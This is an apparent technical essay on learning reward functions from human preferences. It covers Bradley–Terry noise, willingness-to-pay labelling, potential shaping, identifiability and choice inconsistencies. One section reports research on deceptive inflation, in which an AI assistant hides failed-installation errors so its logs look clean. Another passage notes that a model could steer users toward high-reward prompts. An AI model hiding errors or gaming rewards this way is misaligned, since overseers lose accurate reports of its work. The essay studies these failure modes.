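The absurdity seems to remain when the win rates drop from 100% to 95%. Suppose people compare two versions of an essay, one with a typo, and two answers to a medical question, one of which recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. In each pair, they choose the better response 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry then gives both improvements a reward gap of ln 19, or about 2.94, so a system trained on these rewards gains as much from fixing the typo as from fixing the dose. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use a similar contrast in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that choice frequencies can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters.

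Occasional wrong choices may have nothing to do with how much the options differ in value. If people click at random in 10% of comparisons and otherwise choose correctly, any obvious improvement will win 95% of the time. The log-odds of that win rate, 2.94, then depends only on how often people click at random.

Even when people are careful, Bradley–Terry measures every gap relative to the noise in their judgments, and it assumes that noise is the same for every comparison. Suppose fixing the dose is worth 100 and fixing the typo is worth 0.2. Both fixes can win 95% of the time, and so get the same reward gap of 2.94, if people's impressions fluctuate 500 times as much for the medical answers as for the essays. If the medical error is hard to spot and only 60% of people choose the safe answer, its gap falls to 0.41, and fixing the typo adds seven times as much reward as fixing the dose.

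In Debreu's defense, I think people's choices would probably violate the quadruple condition here, so his theorem does not guarantee a scale. But ordinary preference data would not reveal the violation.

Testing this would require people to compare the essays with the medical answers. Suppose they find the clean essay and the safe medical answer equally good, and choose each half the time. Since both fixes win 95% of the time, the condition requires people to split evenly between the essay with the typo and the dangerous medical answer too, but almost everyone would choose the essay. People who label data for RLHF normally compare responses to the same prompt, so they rarely make the choices that would expose the problem.

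Passing the test would still leave room to doubt that win rates track importance, because Debreu's scale is unique only among scales that order gaps by win rate. Debreu's later paper, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, uses one geometrical result to study both utility scales based on lotteries and scales based on the frequency of choice. An agent could have both scales, and neither set of conditions guarantees that they agree.

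### What rankings within a prompt cannot settle

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no number of rankings of responses to the same prompt can determine trade-offs between prompts. Suppose two language models differ only on the essay and the medical question. Model 1 recommends the safe dose but leaves the typo, and Model 2 fixes the typo but recommends the dangerous dose. One developer cares more about the dose, and another cares more about the typo. Both rank the two essays the same way and the two medical answers the same way, so they provide identical data. A training algorithm given only these data must select the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the wrong model.

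The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that ordinal questions are useless. Asking "Which of these two fixes would you rather have?" would distinguish the developers without any numbers. The proof also assumes rankings without noise, whereas Bradley–Terry infers distances from noise. Whitfill and Slocum's argument against Bradley–Terry relies instead on the contrast between spelling and medical errors, and on the fact that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair.

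Their alternative is to ask for willingness to pay. A labeler sees two responses, picks the better one, and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five labelers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgements on responses from two existing datasets. One labeler valued a full answer about data structures 6.34 more than a response that was only a spreadsheet error message. In another comparison, between two accurate explanations of "nuclear family", the difference was 0.13.

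The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics research that found stated and actual payments to be fairly similar. Labelers reported that each judgement took 6–10% longer than a simple choice. On a small set of shared examples, agreement between labelers was about 67%. Some of the data came from a variant in which labelers assigned a value of 1 to a reference improvement and valued other improvements relative to it.

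To test Bradley–Terry, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the choices and another on the payments. They trained the first with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to adjust a language model without training a separate reward model. They trained the second with a version of DPO that fits each reward gap to the stated payment. On held-out data, the model trained on payments predicted payments with 55.92% less squared error than the model trained on choices. This shows that the payments contained a learnable pattern that Bradley–Terry didn't capture. It doesn't show that payments measure importance, and a model trained to predict payments would likely be better at predicting them anyway.

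Whitfill and Slocum also cite the distribution of payments as evidence. They argue that Bradley–Terry implies a logistic distribution, while the actual distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails. This evidence is weaker, because Bradley–Terry makes the noise logistic for each pair but does not specify how gaps are distributed across pairs.

### What training on payments changed

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the payment method favoured a model the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the choice method.

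One simulation used an existing reward model to supply the true rewards. Training on the exact difference in reward between two options produced a 50% higher average reward than training only on which option had the higher reward. People cannot report differences that precisely, so the 50% gain is closer to an upper limit on the benefit than an estimate of it.

Whitfill and Slocum then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real judgements. They measured how often each method favoured the response people preferred in held-out pairs.

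| Pairs counted | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on payments hardly changed the overall success rate, but it shifted successes from style to substance, as one would expect if payments carry information about importance. But the differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. They also depend on how strongly training penalises moving away from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the advantage on pairs weighted by willingness to pay grew from 4 percentage points to 28. With a stronger penalty, both methods favoured the preferred response in only 34% of pairs.

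On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

### Other ways to measure strength of preference

Willingness to pay is one of several possible remedies, and each needs its own assumption about how people's responses relate to how much they care.

| Method | What people provide | What must be true |
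|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A score for each response, such as 1 to 5 | Every step represents the same improvement |
| Willingness to pay | The most they would pay for the better response | Each dollar is worth the same, and people would pay what they say |
| "How many times better?" | A ratio between two values | The values have a real zero, and people can judge the ratio |
| Lotteries | The odds at which a gamble is as good as a sure thing | People value gambles at their expected utility |
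| Response times | The time taken to choose | Among similar comparisons, faster choices reflect stronger preferences |
| Annotator agreement | Several people's choices on the same pair | Larger improvements produce more agreement |
| Comparisons across prompts | A choice between responses to different prompts | People can judge both responses by one standard |

Ratings are familiar and quick, but on a five-point scale the largest possible improvement is four steps and the smallest is one, so the scale cannot represent one improvement as 500 times another. Dollar amounts have no such limit, but a dollar is worth more to some labelers than to others. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each labeler's answers by their standard deviation, which assumes that the labelers' preferences are equally strong overall.

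Answers to ratio questions also have no upper limit. Sempere (2021), in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, presents a web application that asks how many times more valuable one item is than another and combines the answers into a utility function. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, argues that such a question is more concrete than asking for an item's value outright. But people find it hard to answer consistently. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, each spent one to two hours comparing pieces of research with the application. A researcher might say that A was x times as valuable as B and B was y times as valuable as C, but not that A was close to xy times as valuable as C. The researchers also sometimes disagreed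 with each other by several orders of magnitude.

Ratios of value also make no sense when one option is harmful. If the dangerous medical answer is worse than no answer, the safe one can't be some number of times as good. We can avoid this problem by comparing two improvements, for example by asking how many typo fixes would be worth as much as fixing the dose. The reference-improvement variant in Whitfill and Slocum's data uses this kind of ratio.

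Lotteries can measure the same ratio. If someone maximises expected utility and is indifferent between a guaranteed typo fix and a 1-in-500 chance of fixing the dose, they value the dose fix 500 times as much as the typo fix. But their answer will also reflect their attitude to risk and how well they can reason about a 1-in-500 chance. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery questions as future work.

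ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, infers preference strength from response times, which requires no extra questions. It uses the finding that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Because some annotators are faster than others and some texts take longer to read, the method first groups similar comparisons, such as all those by one annotator, and then ranks the comparisons within each group by speed. If an annotator made choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, training pushes the reward model to give the first pair the largest reward gap and the third pair the smallest, with the chosen response ahead in all three. Only the order of the times matters. If a group contains a single comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

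In simulations with response times that varied between groups, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the times removed this benefit, so it came from the information in the times. Kaufmann and colleagues also report gains in language modelling, where they used annotator agreement to indicate the strength of a preference. To check whether a model learns how far apart options are as well as their order, they measure the correlation between true and predicted differences in utility. This requires the true utilities, which are known in a simulation but not for real people.

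These signals help when each pair appears only once, but they do little to answer the objection about importance. People may spot a typo in an essay at a glance and need a minute to compare two medical answers, so ranking by speed would make the typo fix look like the stronger preference. Putting essays and medical answers in separate groups would prevent that mistake, but it would remove any evidence about which fix matters more. Annotator agreement has a more basic problem, because it is itself a win rate.

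Comparisons across prompts can show which improvement is larger. If people rank the safe medical answer above the clean essay, and the essay with the typo above the dangerous answer, then the gap between the medical answers contains the gap between the essays. The ranking alone therefore shows that fixing the dose is a larger improvement than fixing the typo. But it is hard to decide what the question means, because the judge has to compare how good an answer is for a patient with how good an essay is for a reader.

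Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing responses to different prompts, but because it could reduce labeling errors. Rewards usually differ more between responses to different prompts than between responses to the same prompt, so people will make fewer mistakes if they label larger gaps more reliably. In an example with normally distributed rewards, doubling the spread raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. But the experiments used existing reward models to simulate annotators, so responses to all prompts were already judged by a common standard.

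### When the order is enough

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of its scores, not the distances between them. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates several responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Any other scores in the same order would lead to the same selection. Even if the typo fix and the dose fix both get a gap of 2.94, the system will still choose the clean essay and the safe dose.

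Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing Bradley–Terry with an ordinary classifier, which learns to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. They used the classifier's output as the reward to select the best of 500 responses. The classifier generally selected better responses than Bradley–Terry, although Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. So a reward model doesn't need to predict win rates accurately to select good responses, at least with simulated annotators.

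Order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, as in the earlier choice between gambles, or when training has to balance many prompts. Best-of-N sampling treats each prompt separately, so selecting a better medical answer never makes the essay worse. Training changes parameters that affect the responses to every prompt, so improving one response can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training made these tradeoffs without any direct information about which prompts mattered more.

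## How much of a reward function do comparisons leave undetermined?

The examples so far involved scores for finished things, such as an essay or a medical answer, but many AI systems act in steps. A coffee-making robot passes through a series of states, such as having an empty cup and then a full one, and its reward function assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. The value of a whole course of action, called its return, is the sum of these rewards with later ones discounted. When people watch two recordings of the robot and pick the better one, they give evidence about the two returns, but many different sets of step rewards can add up to the same return.

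### Moving reward between steps

Suppose a task goes from a start to a middle to an end, with no discounting. One reward function gives 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, while another gives 6 and 4. The return is 10 under both, so no comparison of whole paths can show which of these reward functions a person has.

The change from 0 and 10 to 6 and 4 is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. We assign each state a number called its potential, Φ, with a potential of 0 for end states, and then set

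new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay and equals 1 when there is no discounting. In the example, the middle state has a potential of 6 and the other two have 0. The reward for the first step is therefore 0 + 6 − 0 = 6, and the reward for the second is 10 + 0 − 6 = 4.

The return stays the same because the agent gains the middle state's potential on entering it and loses it again on leaving. On a longer path, the potential of every intermediate state cancels in the same way, so only the starting state's potential affects the return. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping lowers the return of every path from a given state by that state's potential. If the start had a potential of 3, the steps would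 earn 3 and 4, and the return would fall from 10 to 7. The return of every other path from the start would also fall by 3, so the order of the paths and the differences between their returns would not change.

This also holds with discounting if the formula uses the same γ as the return. If γ is 0.9, the original return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The shaped rewards are 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and 4, so the shaped return is also 5.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.

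### What unlimited data would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions would still fit unlimited data of various kinds. For noisy comparisons, they assume that people choose between returns according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a known amount of noise. They also cover inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer the reward by watching someone act.

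| What researchers observe | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths, down to single steps | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole paths | At least the same shaping, and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of paths | At least multiplying by a positive constant, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and leaves zero at zero |
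| Choices between lotteries over whole paths | The same shaping, and multiplying by a positive constant |
| Behaviour that favours better actions but is noisy | Any potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
| Behaviour that is always optimal | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |

None of these data determine the rewards for steps that cannot happen, and data on whole paths give no information about those for steps that an agent can never reach from a starting state.

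Noisy comparisons of whole paths determine the returns up to a single added constant, because each win rate corresponds to exactly one difference between returns. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the returns. As in the earlier choice between gambles, order alone is not enough to identify the best policies when actions have uncertain results. Skalse and colleagues therefore single out noiseless comparisons as the exception among the data sources in the table. All the others determine which policies are best in the environment where researchers collected the data.

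Mistakes make the data more informative, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the exact shape of the noise. If a 95% win rate can reflect careless clicking as easily as a large improvement, as in the example of the typo and the dangerous dose, unlimited data would give a precise but wrong estimate of the reward gap.

Comparing parts of paths can distinguish the two reward functions in the three-state task. Asked to choose between the first and second steps, someone with rewards of 0 and 10 will almost always choose the second, while someone with rewards of 6 and 4 will choose the first about 88% of the time. The theorem also uses comparisons between a single step and no step, which fix the zero point of the reward scale. But it's hard to get such judgements from real people. A person who sees only the first step may credit it with the reward of 10 that follows,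 and then the choice no longer measures the reward for that step.

### One constant per prompt

When a language model answers a single question, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the path. The table has only one constant for all starting states because it covers the case where people also compare paths with different starts. RLHF usually compares responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant without changing any predicted win rate.

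The constants also make no difference to the usual training method. In KL-regularised training, developers reward the model for good responses but penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model they started with. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the objective as the average of

R(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where R(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives this response, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability, and β is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy that maximises this objective is

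π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Adding a constant c to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every numerator by exp(c/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so the two cancel. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves both halves of this result: reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same comparisons and the same optimal policy.

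DPO uses this freedom to avoid training a separate reward model. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates a theorem that any reward function can be turned into β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), for some policy π, by changing only the constants. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1.10 and 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives them 75% and 25% of the time, so the new rewards are ln(0.75 / 0.5) = 0.41 and ln(0.25 / 0.5) = −0.69. Both are 0.69 lower than before, so the gap between them is still 1.10.

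We cannot compare raw rewards across prompts because the constants can differ between them. If a reward model gives an essay 5 and a medical answer 2, the essay may not be better, and a developer who kept only responses with rewards above 3 could be selecting for prompts with high constants instead of good responses. In a conversation, an early reply affects what the user asks next, and therefore which constant is included in later rewards. If training adds up the rewards for several replies, the model could get a higher total by steering users towards prompts with high constants, even if its replies were no better.

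### Why the unit matters

Doubling all rewards changes how often the trained model gives the best response, even though the same response is still best. The optimal policy depends on the reward R and the penalty weight β only through the ratio R/β, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

If the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, a reward gap of 1.10 and a penalty weight of 1 make the trained model's odds of giving the preferred response exp(1.10) ≈ 3 to 1, or 75%. Halving the weight to 0.5 raises the odds to exp(2.20) ≈ 9 to 1, or 90%. If the reference model gives the preferred response 10% of the time, halving the weight raises the trained model's rate from 25% to 50%.

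| Reward gap | Penalty weight β | Preferred response, if the reference rate is 50% | Preferred response, if the reference rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 1.10 | 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| 2.20 | 1 | 90% | 50% |

The noise in people's choices sets the unit of Bradley–Terry rewards, so it also affects how far training moves the model. The steadier of the two judges described earlier produced a reward gap of 2.20 instead of 1.10 for the same difference in quality. With β = 1, a model trained on that judge's comparisons would give the better response 90% of the time instead of 75%. A developer can compensate by adjusting β, but can't tell from the comparisons how much to adjust it.

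### Separating goals from mistakes

Inferring a goal from comparisons, as from any behaviour, requires an assumption about how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

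The proof gives three explanations of the same behaviour. In the first, the person's planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is, so every reward function fits, including one that gives 0 for everything. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both parts, so the person gets -1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

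The last of these tricks also works on the Bradley–Terry model. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, we can score A 1.10 above B and suppose that the person tends to pick the better option, or score A 1.10 below B and suppose that they tend to pick the worse one. Both accounts predict 75%, and if the second reverses the sign of every score in the first, they agree on every other comparison too.

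Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to generate it, so no such pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The contrived pairs come close to this limit because a few extra lines are enough to construct them from the behaviour. Reversing a sensible pair also takes only a few lines, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether people want what they seem to want or the opposite.

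They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. I find this plausible, but it is a conjecture. The results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program. Even with these caveats, behaviour alone doesn't reveal goals, because the theorem about compatibility doesn't depend on simplicity.

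The result does not mean that people's goals are unknowable, since we often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared "normative assumptions", not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Even asking people what they want requires such an assumption, namely that their answers tend to reflect their goals.

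Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often. This rules out the reversed explanation, so the theorems in the table apply again. But the assumption treats mistakes as random, and many are systematic. Suppose someone can take a shortcut worth 5 now or wait one step for a reward of 10, and they discount a reward one step away to 40% of its value. The later reward is worth 4 to them now, so they usually take the shortcut. A researcher who assumes that the person does not discount will conclude that the later reward is worth less than 5.

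Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the model of the person are safe. One common model of noisy rationality assumes that the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their value. If researchers use this model but the person follows some other pattern, the inferred reward function will still have the correct optimal policies, provided the person takes the best actions most often in every state. To recover the full ranking of policies, the researchers can be wrong only about how noisy the person is, which multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. Skalse and Abate count this error as harmless because it preserves the ranking, but it would change the policy in KL-regularised training. If the researchers assume instead that the person always acts optimally, no error in that assumption is safe.

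Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error about a person's discount factor, or about what their actions are likely to cause, can in the worst case lead to a very inaccurate reward function. On a scale where the distance between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1, the inferred function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. They also prove that small changes in observed behaviour can lead to large errors, but this proof relies on reward functions that are almost zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice.

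### Judges who see only part of what happened

People can also misjudge an outcome because they don't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message, so that the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried the installation.

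Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. A person who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation. They value the empty log at 0.2 × −6 + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2, which is better than −5. Their comparisons will therefore reward the assistant for hiding errors, although they would prefer to see them. They would favor the visible error only if they thought the probability of a hidden failure was above five in six.

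Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy scores better because it makes people overestimate it more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, where a policy sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, an assistant might produce a long, unwanted log because the person would otherwise doubt that the installation had worked. Standard RLHF learns how good an outcome looks to the person. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy isn't truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

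Researchers who know what people believe when they see each log can correct for those beliefs, but sometimes only partly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose a person who sees this log thinks there is a 10% chance that errors were hidden, and values the log at 10. Both kinds of success could be worth 10, or a success with errors left visible could be worth 9 and one with errors hidden 19, since 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19 is also 10. Training on the second set of values would teach the assistant to hide errors. Potential shaping never causes this problem, because it moves reward within a path without changing how that path compares with others from the same start.

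Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated judges in four versions of these installation tasks. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the corrected method found it in three. In one of those three, the data did not determine the reward function, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. When the data do determine the reward function, a small error in the model of people's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than the results on discounting, but researchers would still need to know roughly what each judge believes about events the judge did not see.

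### When the reward has to work somewhere new

Ambiguity in a reward function is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity from potential shaping is harmless within one environment, because shaping never changes which policy is best. But one reason to learn a reward function instead of copying behaviour is to use it in new environments, where the same ambiguity may change the result.

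Two reward functions related by potential shaping can lead to different optimal behaviour if the discount factor changes. Take the three-state task, and add a shortcut from the start to the end that earns 5. Without discounting, the longer path earns 10 and is better. Potential shaping could change its step rewards from 0 and 10 to −600 and 610, which also total 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the longer path earns 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 under the original rewards and is still better. Under the shaped rewards it earns only −600 + 0.99 × 610 = 3.9, so the shortcut looks better. Skalse and Abate use the same reasoning to prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, can cause this problem. But a learning method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to produce −600 and 610, and rewards of 6 and 4 would give 9.96, close to the original 9.9.

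Behaviour is also a poor guide when actions have new effects. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right, the one diagonally up and to the right, or the one diagonally down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing on any of these squares, and another gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both give the opposite rewards for the matching squares on the left and 0 for the squares directly above and below, every action has the same average reward under both, so the agent would behave the same way with either. On a grid that isn't slippery, going right always leads to the square directly to the right, so the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

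Noisy comparisons of whole paths would avoid this problem, because people would compare paths that landed on different squares and their choices would reveal the reward for each square. The ambiguity from potential shaping would remain, but it does not affect which policy is best if only the effects of actions change. The danger is that comparisons place no limits on the rewards for steps that could never happen in the setting where people made their judgements.

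These theorems establish only that a bad reward function could fit the data, not how much harm it would do or how likely a learning method is to choose it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures the possible harm. It considers every reward function that fits the data and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. On the grid that isn't slippery, going right loses nothing under the first reward function but 2 under the second, because it earns −1 when going left would have earned 1. Going left has the same worst-case loss. Going up earns 0 under both reward functions and so loses 1 either way, which makes it the safest single move. If a loss of 1 is too much, a better guarantee requires more data.

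Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting such data from several environments, since different environments can leave different things undetermined. Watching the same person on a grid that isn't slippery would distinguish these two reward functions, because the person would mostly go right under one and left under the other.

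## Is there still one scale when choices are made under different conditions?

Preference data rarely come from a single set of conditions. Different people label different pairs, the menu of options changes, and some researchers ask for a choice while others ask for a price. If the combined answers do not fit one scale, the chooser may be applying one scale noisily, or the conditions may have scales that differ only in their zero or unit. The chooser may also rank the options differently under each condition, in which case no single scale over those options exists.

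### Telling noise from a change of scale

Suppose someone picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and A over C 90% of the time. These win rates fit a Bradley–Terry scale with a gap of 1.10 between A and B and another of 1.10 between B and C. They then compare the same options under a second condition, such as a tight time limit.

| Pair | First condition | Second condition, same scale | Second condition, gaps half as large | Second condition, new order |
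|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 75% | 63% | 40% |
| B over C | 75% | 75% | 63% | 82% |
| A over C | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |

If the scale is the same, the win rates will differ only by chance. If only the unit has changed, the log-odds for every pair will have changed by the same factor (one half in the table). No positive factor can account for the last column, because the person now usually picks B over A. If the order stays the same but one gap shrinks more than another, the two conditions share an ordinal scale but not an interval scale. A change in the scale's zero point would not affect the win rates.

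Small samples make it easy to mistake noise for a change in preference order. If A beats B in 55 of 100 comparisons under one condition and 45 of 100 under the other, the difference is only 1.4 standard errors. Even if the true win rates are 55% and 45%, researchers need about 400 comparisons under each condition to put both rates two standard errors from 50%. With many options, researchers can fit one scale to all the data and a separate scale to each condition, then see which predicts held-out comparisons better.

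It also helps to check that each condition has its own scale. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes an axiom that generalises the earlier test on A and C by allowing any fixed function to predict the A–C win rate from the A–B and B–C win rates. If no function works, the condition has no scale of this kind.

A person's scale can seem to change when it has not, because the effect of one feature of an option may depend on another. Cousins and colleagues allow for this in their study of choices about which patient should receive a kidney. For example, someone might give weight to a patient's dependents only if the patient is young. A formula that gives dependents a fixed bonus would make this person look inconsistent, but one scale can represent their choices if the formula lets the bonus depend on the patient's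 age.

### Joining scales from separate conditions

Two sets of comparisons made under different conditions give scales with separate zeros, for the same reason that separate prompts do. The scales may also have separate units, because people may choose more noisily under one condition. Researchers can join the scales with bridging comparisons, in which people choose between an option under one condition and an option under the other. They can also use anchors, which are options that appear under both conditions and that they assume are worth the same in each.

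One anchor fixes the zero of the scale, and a second fixes the unit. The freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit in the same way. Suppose anchors P and Q score 0 and 1 under the first condition, and 3 and 5 under the second. To convert the second scale to the first, we subtract 3 and divide by 2. An option Y that scored 6 under the second condition then scores 1.5 on the first scale, below an option X that scored 2 under the first condition.

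This conclusion depends on the assumption about the anchors. If P is worth the same under both conditions but the step from P to Q is worth twice as much under the second, Y's converted score should be 3, and Y is better than X. A third anchor would only partly test the assumption, because its two scores should agree after conversion if the assumption holds, but they would also agree if every difference under the second condition had doubled in value. Only a comparison between X and Y, each under its own condition, would show directly which is better.

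### When the rest of the menu matters

Under Luce's rule, adding an option to a menu never changes the odds between the options already there. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. (It is a different condition from the independence that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires of lotteries.)

The standard counterexample to Luce's rule involves a traveller who drives to work half the time and takes a red bus the other half. A second company then starts running blue buses on the same route at the same times. Luce's rule predicts that the traveller will use the car, the red bus and the blue bus a third of the time each. But a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of a bus will still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. Debreu raised the problem in 1960 using an example about recordings of classical music, and the economist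 Daniel McFadden later made the bus version famous.

Pairwise comparisons would not reveal this failure. The traveller picks either bus over the car half the time, and picks the red bus over the blue one half the time, so Bradley–Terry fits all three win rates perfectly by giving every option the same score. Those scores are reasonable, but Luce's rule treats the noise in the two buses' appeal as if it were independent, when anything that makes the red bus attractive on a particular morning makes the blue one attractive too. Thurstone's original formula can represent this because it includes the correlation between the noise in two options.

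The economist Amartya Sen gave examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) where a person's preference between two options depends on what else is available. A polite guest who sees one apple left in the bowl takes nothing, but takes that same apple if there is a second one beside it. In another, a person would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but goes home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

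In the first example, the menu changes what taking the apple means, and in the second, the person learns something about the acquaintance from the menu. Neither person seems irrational. But if we list the guest's options as "this apple" and "nothing," no pair of utilities fits both choices. Sen concluded that we cannot judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about what the chooser is trying to do.

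### Choosing one option and paying more for another

How people rank two options can also depend on whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of $10 and another gives a 10% chance of $90, so both pay $9 on average. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people offered pairs like this often choose the first bet but demand a higher price for the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott found the same effect in 1979 with real money and tighter controls, although they had suspected that it came from careless experiments.

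If someone chooses the likely win over the long shot but prices the likely win at $8 and the long shot at $12, their answers seem to form a cycle. Going by these prices, they should prefer the long shot to a sure $10 and a sure $10 to the likely win, but they chose the likely win over the long shot. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sure amount that lay between the two prices. Relatively few people made cyclical choices. Most reversals occurred because people had priced the long shot above a sure amount they would choose over it, perhaps because a question about dollars draws attention to the size of the prize.

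Choices and prices therefore do not always measure the same scale, which is a concern for the payment data that Whitfill and Slocum collected. Labelers priced only the response they had already picked, so a price could not contradict the choice within a pair. But a labeler could name a higher price for one improvement and still choose the other if offered both. Detecting this would require asking labelers to choose between improvements.

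### When money is worth more in the rain

Bets can measure how likely someone thinks an event is, as well as how much they value the outcomes. Suppose someone will accept an even-money bet on rain, winning $1 if it rains and losing $1 if it stays dry, but would refuse any worse odds. At this limit the possible gain and loss balance:

chance of rain × value of $1 in rain = chance of dry weather × value of $1 in dry weather

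One explanation is that the person thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and values money equally in both kinds of weather. Another is that they think the chance is 1/3 and value money twice as much in rain, perhaps because they would need a taxi. This also balances, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. More bets on the weather would not show which explanation is right, because the chance of rain always enters a bet's value multiplied by the value of money in rain.

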